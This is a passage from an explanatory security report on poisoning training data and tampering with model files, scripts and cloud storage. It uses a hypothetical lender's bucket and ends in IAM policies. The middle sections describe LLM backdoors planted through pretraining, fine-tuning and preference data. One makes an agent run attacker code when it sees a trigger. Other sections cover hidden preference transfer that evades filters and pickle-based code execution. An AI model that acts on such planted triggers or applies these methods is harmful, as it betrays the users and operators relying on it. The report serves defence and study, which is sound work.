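Their fine-tuning tests are closer to what a company with its own bucket would face, because fine-tuning sets are small and customers usually store them themselves. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly. The Llama model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger or contained only a similar phrase, and its scores on standard language tests hardly changed.

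Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow set of behaviours and did not check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first long stage of training on general text, would survive the later stages. They therefore don't claim to have demonstrated an attack from start to finish. They also note that researchers have studied attackers' access to fine-tuning data much less than attackers' access to the public web.

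### Medical misinformation in training text

An attacker may also spread false information without a trigger. Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site.

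Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* identifies the dataset as The Pile, a large public text collection that includes medical literature. According to Futurism, the team generated 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. The team then replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or word fragments), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation from about 2,000 articles, which increased harmful content by 4.8%.

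That effect is much smaller than a backdoor's when its trigger appears. The Pile already contains much accurate medical text, and because training minimises the average error, accurate passages about vaccines counter the false ones. The result is still worrying, because a patient who asks an ordinary question can get the false answer. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) adds that such a model is not easy to recognise as corrupted. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team did the research, blames language models' dependence on "unverified training data", according to his hospital, NYU Langone.

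The lender can trust its own records more than text from the open web, because it made the decisions they describe. But if too many people can write to the bucket, the lender no longer knows whether the records match those decisions.

### Why the number may depend on the behaviour

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a general rule for how much poisoned data a model can withstand. Under this conjecture, if even the best training method needs at least *n* clean examples to get a particular prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than about *N* ÷ *n* poisoned examples in a dataset of *N*. The rule gives this limit only to within a constant factor.

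A method that can learn the task from *n* examples could pick them at random from the dataset. If *N* ÷ *n* examples are poisoned, a random pick of *n* contains one of them on average. A task that takes 100 examples to learn could therefore tolerate roughly 1,000 poisoned rows among the lender's 100,000, while a task that takes 10,000 examples could tolerate only about ten.

The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows what the clean data looks like and can both add and remove examples. That is unrealistic for someone posting text on the web but quite realistic for someone with read and write access to a bucket. Wang and colleagues proved it only for some simplified tasks, including one in which the learner can only memorise unrelated labels and one in which each class forms a regular cloud of points.

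One of their supporting theorems applies to the district. To make one kind of dataset indistinguishable from another, an attacker has to alter *N* × *δ* examples on average, where *δ* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds give to any event. Compare the real data with data in which the district's applicants have a 50% approval rate. The district accounts for 2% of rows and the rates differ by 20 points, so *δ* is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and the attacker has to alter 400 rows. Counting directly gives the same number, since relabelling 400 of the 1,400 approvals leaves 1,000 approvals and 1,000 refusals, and relabelling one more makes refusals the majority. If the district had only 200 rows, about 40 would be enough. A random sample contains few members of a small group, which makes the group both harder to learn about and easier to attack.

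This doesn't explain the near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found, because *N* ÷ *n* grows with the dataset. The conjecture concerns overturning a prediction that clean examples support, so more clean examples make that harder. A backdoor may differ because it adds a response to an input that hardly appears in the clean data, so extra clean text doesn't counteract it. The number of poisoned examples should then depend mainly on how many the model needs to learn the new behaviour, and a complicated behaviour would presumably need more examples than producing gibberish does. Souly and colleagues leave that question to future work.

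### Backdoors after further training

After pretraining a language model, companies normally fine-tune it on sample answers and then often train it on preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first uses the pairs to train a separate reward model, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well on it. Poisoned data in the early stages would matter less if these later stages removed backdoors.

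Results depend on when the attacker plants the backdoor and what the backdoor does. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning stage of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Altering 90 of those refusals (2%) made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger phrase. After clean preference training by either method, compliance fell to almost zero.

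The backdoor came back when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference data. They altered 0.5% of the refusal examples, about 22, and swapped the better and worse answers in 1% of the preference pairs. After DPO, their smallest model complied with every harmful request that contained the trigger. When they poisoned 1.5% of the pairs and none of the refusals, it complied with 92.8% of these requests. They treat the two attacks as having equal poisoning budgets, but the percentages are shares of different datasets, so the number of altered examples may differ.

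With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect by itself. When the fine-tuning data was poisoned as well, it worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that a team that tests the stages separately will underestimate the danger. A policy like the lender's increases that danger, because one role that covers a whole bucket gives access to the data for every stage.

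A backdoor from pretraining can be more durable. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, and all the later training data was clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. One trigger was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up in an ordinary request.

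They gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if it issued the harmful command at least once.

| Model size | Success with a file path as trigger | Success with the rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates were measured after fine-tuning, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The later stages barely reduced them. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, success was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 91.3% after DPO. The figures look high because they count the best of 32 attempts. If all requests were equally susceptible, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per attempt, and to more if some requests were more susceptible than others. An attacker who can wait for many users to trigger the backdoor may not need a higher rate.

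The form of the poisoned documents mattered as much as the trigger. Some documents imitated a conversation in which an assistant gives the harmful command. Others stated, in the style of a manual or a forum answer, that the trigger calls for that command. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 3.2% for the imitated conversations and 92.7% for the plain statements. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean data replaces a learned style of answering but not a learned fact.

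At 0.1%, there were about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. With the rare-string trigger and only 2,500 documents, the attack's success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, which fits the idea that harder behaviours need more examples. The evidence for this is thin, because the 2,500-document result comes from a single training run and the experiments differ in other ways, including the clean training that followed.

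The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, describes an earlier study with similar findings. Poisoning 0.1% of pretraining data had effects that outlasted fine-tuning and DPO for three of the four aims tested: producing gibberish, changing the model's beliefs and making it reveal its instructions. The effect on the fourth aim, getting the model to comply with harmful requests, persisted less well. A plausible reason is that safety training covers harmful requests but includes little about strange file paths or false facts.

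A company that fine-tunes an existing model on its own data usually does no safety training afterwards. The fine-tuning set in its bucket is the last data the model learns from, so there is no later training on clean data to weaken a backdoor.

### What content filters miss

A team may try to find poisoned examples by filtering the data before training. The simplest filters look for unusual words, known harmful phrases or examples that differ from the rest. More elaborate ones use a language model to judge each example. All of them depend on poisoned examples looking different from clean ones.

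*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests anomaly filters on a fine-tuning set in which 2% of the examples were poisoned. The filters flagged the 2% of examples that looked most suspicious. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378. Because the filters flagged about as many examples as were poisoned, this score means that the best one caught roughly 38% of the poisoned examples and that about 62% of the examples it flagged were clean. The poisoned examples were ordinary, relevant questions and answers with no harmful content.

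In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the defender much greater advantages. They told one language model to love a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 everyday prompts concisely. Then they deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. When asked to name their favourites, these models chose the target much more often than models trained on clean answers.

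The effect survived all 11 data-level defences tested. One defence used a language model as a judge and told it exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. The judge removed even a list of party supplies that included "bin liners" from the British dataset, but the remaining answers still passed on the preference. Having another model paraphrase every answer didn't stop the effect either. Simple filters stopped more conventional attacks in the same study, so filtering is still worthwhile against careless attackers.

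The attack has a serious limitation for outsiders, because every answer in the main experiments was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues diluted the data, success depended on the share of answers that were poisoned, not the number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 answers worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite, that the number mattered and not the share. A general preference has no trigger, so clean answers may pull the model back towards its normal preferences, which would make their number matter too. Someone who can write to the whole bucket could replace every answer, so full poisoning is realistic in that case.

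*Be Kind, Rewrite* proposes rewriting training examples to remove whatever an attacker hid in them. That may work when the poison lies in particular words, but the paraphrasing result in *Phantom Transfer* suggests that it will not work against every attack.

Even a nearly perfect filter may not be enough for very large datasets. If a filter caught 99% of the 500,000 documents in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, 5,000 would remain, twice the number at which a weak backdoor persisted. The plain statements also look like ordinary technical writing, so 99% would be optimistic.

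The lender's relabelled rows would be just as hard to spot, because each one describes a real applicant with a plausible income and ends in a refusal, like thousands of genuine rows. Unlike a collector of web text, however, the lender can check its rows against the original decisions in its loan database. If an employee checked 500 of the 100,000 rows at random, the sample would contain three of the 600 altered rows on average, and the chance of missing all of them would be about 5%. This works however natural the altered rows look, provided that the person who changed the bucket could not change the database.

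### Training that tolerates some poison

Another kind of defence limits the effect of each poisoned row that gets through. Wang and colleagues discuss Deep Partition Aggregation, which splits the dataset into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' predictions by majority vote. Suppose the lender sorts its rows into 101 parts by application number. Changing a label then affects only one model. If all 101 models agree about an applicant, an attacker would have to alter rows in at least 51 parts to change the result.

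If the conjecture is true, no defence can beat this by more than a constant factor, as long as the individual models need as few examples as possible to learn. Wang and colleagues doubled the number of poisoned examples that the method provably withstands on one image dataset, and tripled it on another, by helping the individual models learn more from the same images.

Training a separate model on each of 100 parts of the data would not protect the district. Each part contains about 20 of the district's rows, and 600 relabelled rows spread evenly would add about six false refusals to each. In a typical part, that cuts the approvals from 14 to eight, so most of the models would refuse applications from the district. Each model also learns from only 1% of the data and will probably be less accurate. Few teams could justify using this method for a large language model, because they would have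 to train many models, each on a fraction of the text.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, researchers poisoned models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. Neither the experiments nor the warnings from Datadog and Tenable about writable training buckets document a real attack on a production model through its bucket.

Reported cases are a poor guide to how often altered training data skews a model's outputs. If altered data made a lender's model refuse every applicant from one district, each applicant would see only their own refusal and couldn't know that the others had been refused too. The lender would have nothing to report until it tested the model by district on clean data or compared its training rows with the original decisions.

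## What write access does to model files and pipeline code

The shared role also lets someone change the finished model in `models` and the scripts in `code`, so they could make the lender's model refuse applicants from one district without altering the training data. Some of these files contain code that the lender's machines run, so anyone who replaces one can make those machines do things unrelated to loans.

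### Model files that contain instructions

Python, the usual programming language for machine learning, includes a module called pickle that saves an object from a running program to a file and rebuilds it later. Many teams save their models with pickle, either directly or through joblib, a toolkit that uses pickle internally.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that a simple simulated machine inside Python follows one by one to rebuild an object. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky instructions into three kinds: those that import a function or class by name, those that call it, and those that alter an existing object. A normal file for the lender's model would import the class for logistic regression, create an empty model and fill in the weights. A malicious file could import the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command the attacker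 chooses. Python runs the instructions in both files, because pickle by default doesn't limit what a file may import.

Hadad (2026) points out in *Pickle in the Middle* that the malicious code runs while the file is loading, before the program can check what kind of object it has received. A model server that accepts only loan models would therefore reject the file only after the code had run. Hawkins adds that an attacker can append code to a working model instead of replacing it. The server could then start normally and give the same recommendations as before.

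Other formats hold only data. Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022, and GGUF, a format designed for running language models quickly, followed in August 2023. Files in both formats contain tables of numbers and descriptions of them, with no instructions to import or call anything. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *PickleBall* that Safetensors has also passed independent security audits. They place ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel in between because both allow some operations that an attacker could abuse in particular settings, but they know of no real attacks through either.

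A model archive can be unsafe even if its weights file is safe, because it may also contain scripts. Aqua Security showed this with a model that included a file called `inference.py`. SageMaker runs one function from that file when it loads the model and another when it makes a prediction. SageMaker ran the file even with `trust_remote_code` turned off, because that setting controls only how Hugging Face's own library loads models.

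The cleaning and training jobs run the scripts in the lender's `code` prefix, so anyone who can overwrite a script can run code in those jobs without needing a special file format.

### Changing the weights directly

A model file in a format that can't run code can still contain the wrong weights. Suppose the lender's logistic regression adds a weight for the district to the score of every applicant from there. The score is log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of approval. An applicant with a 70% chance of approval scores 0.85, and one with a 40% chance scores −0.41.

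Lowering the district's weight by 1.25 therefore moves an applicant from 70% to 40%, the same fall that 600 false labels caused in the earlier example. If the lender approves anyone above 50%, applicants from the district would now need an original chance above about 78% to get a loan. The intruder has done this by changing one number, without retraining the model. The loan records are still correct, so checking the labels or the data files' hashes finds no problem.

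Testing the model by district would reveal the change, but the lender probably tests a model before it saves the final version, and the intruder changes the file afterwards. The lender should therefore record the file's hash when it tests the model, and have the server check the file against that hash before loading it. Training a new model from scratch on the correct records would remove the altered weight, but continuing to train the altered model might not.

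A large language model has no single weight for a district, so an intruder could instead download the model, train it further on poisoned examples on their own machine and upload the result. The model would then get no further training on clean data, which might have weakened a backdoor. If the model uses a fine-tuning adapter, the intruder would only need to replace the adapter. Hawkins lists hidden behaviour among the things an attacker could add to a stolen model. However, his demonstration and the ones below run code on somebody's machines and don't measure changes in a model's decisions.

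### IBM's replacement of a SageMaker model

The intruder in Hawkins's demonstration has AWS keys with two ready-made policies, AmazonS3FullAccess and AmazonSageMakerReadOnly. The intruder uses them to download a registered model, adds code to a pickle file inside it, then repacks the archive and uploads it to the same place. When the company next deploys the model, the code gives the intruder a remote command line on the machine that serves it. Hawkins's team did the same in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's counterpart to SageMaker, after tricking a data scientist into granting them an access token.

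As with copying a model, an intruder could manage with less access than these two policies give. The lender's shared role would be enough.

Hawkins reports no reply from AWS. His attack doesn't depend on a fault in SageMaker, which loaded the file the customer had told it to load. AWS did treat a closely related problem as a flaw in May 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) concerns ModelBuilder, a part of SageMaker's Python toolkit that prepares models for deployment and is supposed to check that nobody has changed them since it prepared them. The toolkit skipped this check for the Triton model server, so anyone who could write to the model's location in S3 could swap in a malicious pickle file. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3060*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, the code would then run with the permissions of the SageMaker execution role.

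### Altered scripts in Azure Machine Learning

The cloud security company Orca Security got a similar result without a model file. Azure Machine Learning keeps the scripts for each step of a pipeline in a storage account linked to the team's workspace. Orca's researcher created a user with only read and write access to that storage account, then overwrote one of the scripts as that user. The folder names were the same in every workspace the researcher checked, so they gave no protection.

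The next scheduled job ran the new script, which fetched a secret from the workspace's key vault (Azure's store for passwords and keys) and printed it in the job's log. The low-privilege user could read the log because Azure saves it in the same storage account.

The researcher then used the altered script to make the storage-only user an Owner of the subscription, with full control over everything under that Azure account. This worked because Azure's single sign-on setting, which is on by default, lets code on a compute instance (the rented machine that runs the job) act as the person who created the machine. In the test, that person was already an Owner.

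Microsoft replied that the behaviour was intended, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the compute instance. It clarified its documentation and promised to turn off single sign-on by default in a future version. It also changed the service so that jobs run from a snapshot of the component's code. Editing a script in storage now affects existing or scheduled jobs only after somebody registers or updates the component. Orca still advises customers to restrict write access, since an altered file could affect later jobs.

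The same storage account holds the team's notebooks. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* explains how someone with read and write access to them can add a block of code and hide it and its output in the notebook editor. The code runs when the owner or a schedule runs the whole notebook, and it can obtain an access token for the owner or for the machine's own identity. NetSPI, a security testing company, also found that a user with the Reader role on the workspace could obtain the storage account's keys, which gave write access to the notebooks, but Microsoft promptly fixed this flaw.

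### Uploads to a bucket the attacker owned

Hadad, who works for Unit 42, needed no access to the victim's project. He studied the Vertex AI SDK for Python, the library developers use to work with Google's Vertex AI. When a developer uploads a model, the SDK copies the files to a staging bucket, and a Google service then reads them from there.

If the developer didn't name a staging bucket, the SDK built a name from the project's ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an attacker who knew the project's ID could create the bucket first in their own project. They would let any Google Cloud account read and upload files there, so the victim's upload would succeed and Google's service could read the uploaded files.

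The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to swap the model. Hadad used a small program that started automatically whenever a file arrived, and recorded this sequence:

| Seconds after the upload | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The victim's SDK uploaded the model |
| 0.8 | The attacker's program detected it |
| 1.4 | The program replaced it with a malicious pickle file |
| 2.5 | Google's service read the replacement |

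The original file was only 601 bytes, so the timing may differ for a model of realistic size. When the victim deployed the model, the code sent the attacker an access token for the account running the server. That account belonged to Google's side of the service and could read models from the customer's other deployments. Unit 42 reported similar access in 2024, and Google fixed it, but the fix evidently didn't cover this route. The token also let the attacker list the names of the customer's datasets and tables in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service.

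The attack worked only if the staging bucket didn't exist yet, which is normal for a project new to Vertex AI in that region, and the developer hadn't chosen a different bucket. Hadad found the flaw in SDK versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, then the newest. Google gave the report top priority and released two fixes. Version 1.144.0, on 31 March 2026, added a random string to the bucket's name, and version 1.148.0, on 15 April, added a check that the bucket belongs to the user's project.

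The only open policy was on the attacker's bucket. The victim's policies were not at fault, since a developer who uploads models needs permission to write to storage. A rule that allowed uploads only to the company's own buckets would have helped, but a review of those buckets would have found no mistakes.

The Hacker News reported that Unit 42 had seen no real attacks using the flaw. At the time of its article, the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier many companies use to find out what to update. It advised checking the SDK's version in notebooks and automated jobs as well as production systems. Google had dealt with a similar mistake two months earlier. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes a predictable bucket name in Vertex AI Experiments that allowed code execution, model theft and poisoning across customers, in versions from 1.21.0 until the fix in 1.133.0.

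### From a loaded model to other services' scripts

In Aqua Security's demonstration, a SageMaker user loaded a malicious model that Aqua had prepared for Hugging Face. The code in its `inference.py` ran under the old quick-setup role, which could write to every bucket in the account. It searched for buckets whose names begin with `aws-glue-assets-`, where AWS's data-preparation service Glue keeps its job scripts, and added code to those scripts that would steal the Glue job's credentials at its next run.

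Glue's default role had full access to S3 at the time, so the attacker could then change files in other buckets. Aqua's examples include the template files that CloudFormation, an AWS service for setting up cloud systems, reads from a bucket. An attacker who altered a template just before an administrator used it could have CloudFormation create a new role with administrator rights. The attacker would not need the administrator's password or keys, because the administrator would run the altered template.

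AWS narrowed the default roles and also made sure that its Cloud Development Kit, a tool for writing such templates, uploads them only to buckets in the user's own account.

### How far a write permission reaches

In general, anyone who can write a file can use the permissions of every identity that later runs the file or loads it in a way that can run code. To find everything a person could do, the lender can start with that person's own permissions and list the files they can write. It then adds the permissions of every identity that runs or loads those files, and repeats the search with the larger set until it finds nothing new.

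Suppose the lender hires a contractor to maintain the cleaning script and lets him write only to `code`. He can't read the loan records. But the cleaning job runs his script under the shared role, which has full control of `lender-ml`, so the script can read those records and write to `models`. If an engineer with administrator rights opens the model on her laptop to investigate a complaint, any code in it runs with her laptop's access.

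| What the intruder can write | Who loads it | What code in the file could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts in `code` | The cleaning and training jobs | Everything the shared role can do |
| A pickle checkpoint | The training job, after an interruption | The same |
| A pickle model in `models` | The model server | The same, plus incoming loan applications |
| The same model | An engineer investigating a complaint | Whatever access the engineer has |
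| A CSV file in `data` | The cleaning and training jobs | Nothing, though it can skew the model |

The last row depends on the file format. CSV files contain plain text, but NumPy files, a common Python format for tables of numbers, can contain pickled objects. If the lender switched its training data to NumPy files with pickled objects and its script allowed pickle when loading them, write access to `data` would allow as much as write access to `code`.

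An attacker could realistically use write access to run code on an engineer's computer. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1888* describes a flaw in the SageMaker toolkit in which an attacker could tamper with a job's stored results, and the attacker's code would then run in the Python program of whoever fetched them. That person may have far more access than the job did.

The bucket's policy doesn't show how far write access reaches, because it lists who may write but not who will load the file afterwards. That reach can also grow without anyone changing the policy. If the lender later gives its model server access to the customer database, everyone who can write to `models` gets a route to that database.

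### Microsoft's position and Orca's

Microsoft applies a version of this rule in its documentation, treating storage access as equivalent to compute access. It warns customers not to give people access to a workspace's storage account unless they should also have access to the workspace's machines and identities. The warning is correct because the account contains code that the workspace runs. Microsoft (2023) had already recommended least-privilege access and logging of writes for storage accounts that host code for Azure Functions, its service for running small programs.

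Orca objects that the attack worked under supported default settings and went well beyond the workspace. The documentation warns that a person who can edit the stored code gains access to "workspace data and credentials", but Orca's user became an Owner of the whole subscription. The extra access came from single sign-on, which gave the machine its creator's permissions. An administrator who accepted the documented risk still wouldn't expect a person with storage access to be able to take over unrelated systems.

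Microsoft's position is a sound basis for deciding who gets access, but Orca has the better argument about the defaults. Orca's report prompted Microsoft to clarify its documentation, but an administrator granting a storage role has little reason to look there for a warning about compute machines. The move to snapshots also weakens the claim that storage access must mean compute access, because editing a stored script no longer changes jobs already scheduled. Notebooks need a separate fix because the snapshots Orca describes cover pipeline component code.

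AWS did issue a bulletin for code execution through S3 write access, but its toolkit had included an integrity check that failed, whereas Azure's storage had promised no such check. AWS advised customers who couldn't update immediately to let only trusted principals write to the model's location, which was close to Microsoft's advice.

### How many models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues found that, in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle model. Repositories with pickle models had over 2.1 billion downloads a month in total, about 1.7 billion of them from repositories that also offered Safetensors. Owners often keep the pickle file for compatibility after converting a model, so users may still load it.

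Qin and colleagues found a much lower share, 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure includes older repositories and goes by file extensions, while Qin and colleagues also checked whether doubtful files really used pickle, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. New repositories do seem to use pickle much less, but the older ones remain. Even among the new ones, a pickle model from OpenAI had 7.2 million downloads a month.

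Both studies describe public models. A private bucket may look quite different, especially if it holds small models saved with joblib. The lender could easily store the few weights of a logistic regression in a plain text file instead. Its server must then refuse every other format, because if it loads whatever it finds in `models`, an intruder can upload a pickle file.

Teams that have to keep using pickle can restrict what it may import. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, has by default used a loader that permits only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model this loader would reject. Some libraries therefore turn the protection off for their users. One is flair, a text-processing library whose model for recognising names had over a million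 downloads.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which uses each library's source code to work out a separate list of permitted functions. It blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could try to misuse the functions it permits.

### What scanners miss

Scanners examine a pickle file without loading it. Hugging Face, which hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026 according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), runs several scanners and shows users the results. Qin and colleagues found results for 8,859 recent files. Hugging Face had marked 2,998 of them, about a third, with "caution" and only 21 as unsafe. The caution label is so common that it gives users little information about any particular file.

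Qin and colleagues tested three scanners. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models. Fickling flagged nearly all the harmless models it could scan, and ModelScan could scan only about 70% of the files. All three failed to scan malicious models packed in a way that the machine-learning framework can open but the scanner can't. ModelScan also missed every example of a new attack in which a file changes Python's list of numbered shortcuts and then calls a dangerous function by number, so that the function's name never appears in the usual place.

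The DITTO scanner follows a model file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then infers the purpose of each from its context. In tests by the team that built it, DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The team also chose the test files, so attackers who study DITTO may find gaps that the tests didn't cover.

A scanner looks for code, so it wouldn't notice the district's altered weight in any format.

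### Signed models

A signature can catch any change to a file, including an altered weight. The training job calculates a short code from the file and a secret key, and the model server checks the code before loading the file. An intruder who changes the file can't produce a matching code without the key.

The SageMaker toolkit signed models with an HMAC, which uses the same key to make and check signatures. The toolkit stored this key as a readable setting so the server could check signatures. According to AWS's May 2026 bulletin, anyone who could view the model's configuration could copy the key. If they could also write to S3, they could sign a malicious model, and the server would accept it.

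Four months later, AWS reported the same mistake in another part of the toolkit in *CVE-2026-83551* (2026). An intruder could read the key in a pipeline's definition and use it to run code in another user's pipeline in the same account. Version 3 of the toolkit now signs with a private key that stays on the user's own machine and checks the signatures with a public key, which an intruder can't use to sign anything. For version 2, AWS removed the stored key.

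Even after the update, models built with the affected versions may still contain the readable key until their owners rebuild them. Owners of existing pipelines also have to update the pipeline definitions.

How widely models are signed is hard to judge because the studies of Hugging Face count models by file format. If a company signed all its models but distributed them as pickle, those studies would still count them as unsafe.

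A signature also proves only that the holder of the key signed the file. If the lender's shared role could use the signing key, an intruder with that role could sign anything. If somebody altered the training script, the training job would sign whatever the script produced. The June model from the earlier example would have a valid signature too, although its training data included the altered `train-02.csv`. An intruder could copy the June model over the September one in `models`, and the server would accept it unless the server's settings also specified the exact model to load.

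## How least-privilege rules limit the damage

Even if the lender checks its files against hashes, keeps old versions under retention locks and signs its models, one role may still be able to delete or replace almost everything else in the bucket. Least privilege means giving each identity only the permissions its task requires, so that someone who takes over one job can do only what that job could do. For the lender, this means replacing the shared role with four narrower ones and reorganizing the bucket slightly.

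### Four roles in place of one

The lender first splits `data` into `data/incoming`, for new records, and `data/approved`, for files that staff have checked. It also moves the cleaning scripts to `code/clean` and the training scripts to `code/train`, so that a contractor who maintains the cleaning scripts can't use them to reach the training job. Engineers update the scripts under their own identities, and none of the four roles can write to `code`.

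| Role | Who uses it | What it can read | What it can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | The export, cleaning and labelling jobs | `data/incoming`, `code/clean` | New files in `data/incoming` |
| Training | The training job | `data/approved`, `code/train`, `checkpoints` | `checkpoints` |
| Release | A copying job that an employee starts | `data/incoming`, `checkpoints` | New files in `data/approved` and `models` |
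| Serving | The model server | `models` | Nothing |

The ingestion role can add files but can't delete or replace them. Withholding the delete permission doesn't prevent replacement, because the write permission also allows overwriting. The lender accepts an upload only if the request includes an instruction called `If-None-Match`, which makes S3 refuse the upload if a file with that name exists. Bucket owners have been able to require this instruction through a bucket policy since November 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations* (2024).

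AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* gives sample policies. Large files need a second statement because programs upload them in parts, and the requests that send the parts can't include the instruction. S3 makes the check when it joins the parts. The first sample allows uploads that include the instruction but doesn't deny others, so a user with a broader write permission from another policy can still upload without it. The lender has to remove any other write permission from the ingestion role or add a deny.

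The release job copies datasets that staff have checked and models that they have tested. It doesn't open the files, because loading a pickle model would run any code inside it with the job's permission to write to `models`. The lender tests models under the training role instead, where any such code gains no access that the training job didn't already have.

The release role should not be able to replace files either, but AWS's documentation and announcements conflict on whether this works for copies. According to the documentation, copying into a prefix with such a policy always fails, with or without the instruction. *Amazon S3 adds conditional write functionality to copy operations* (AWS News, 2025), which summarizes an October 2025 announcement, reports that copies now support the instruction. The documentation is probably out of date, but the lender should test a copy before relying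 on the rule.

The serving role needs the least access. AWS's general permissions for a model server include listing the bucket's contents, but the narrower example in its documentation omits this and lets the server read only the named model file.

Separate roles don't help if everyone can use all of them. Whoever starts a job passes a role to SageMaker, and AWS's example policy for a notebook that starts jobs lets the notebook pass any role in the account. The policy's condition restricts only which service receives the role. The same is true of the version AWS offers for teams that want tighter permissions. The lender should limit that permission to the training role, so that an analyst who starts training jobs can't start one under the release role. It must also delete the old shared role once every job has moved, or anyone who can pass that role could keep using it.

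### The training role's policy

The policy below assumes that the lender's account number is 111122223333 and that its jobs run inside a private network.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "ListInputs",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lender-ml",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": {
          "s3:prefix": [
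            "data/approved/*",
            "code/train/*",
            "checkpoints/*"
          ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ReadInputs",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::lender-ml/data/approved/*",
        "arn:aws:s3:::lender-ml/code/train/*",
        "arn:aws:s3:::lender-ml/checkpoints/*"
      ]
    },
    {
      "Sid": "WriteCheckpoints",
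      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lender-ml/checkpoints/*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "OwnBucketsOnly",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "s3:*",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": {
          "aws:ResourceAccount": "111122223333"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "UseDataKey",
      "Effect": "Allow",
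      "Action": ["kms:Decrypt", "kms:GenerateDataKey"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:kms:eu-west-2:111122223333:key/data-key-id"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "WriteLogs",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "logs:CreateLogGroup",
        "logs:CreateLogStream",
        "logs:DescribeLogStreams",
        "logs:PutLogEvents"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-2:111122223333:log-group:/aws/sagemaker/TrainingJobs*"
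    },
    {
      "Sid": "FetchContainer",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "ecr:BatchCheckLayerAvailability",
        "ecr:GetDownloadUrlForLayer",
        "ecr:BatchGetImage"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:ecr:eu-west-2:111122223333:repository/lender-train"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "MetricsAndLogin",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["cloudwatch:PutMetricData", "ecr:GetAuthorizationToken"],
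      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "JoinNetwork",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "ec2:DescribeVpcs",
        "ec2:DescribeSubnets",
        "ec2:DescribeDhcpOptions",
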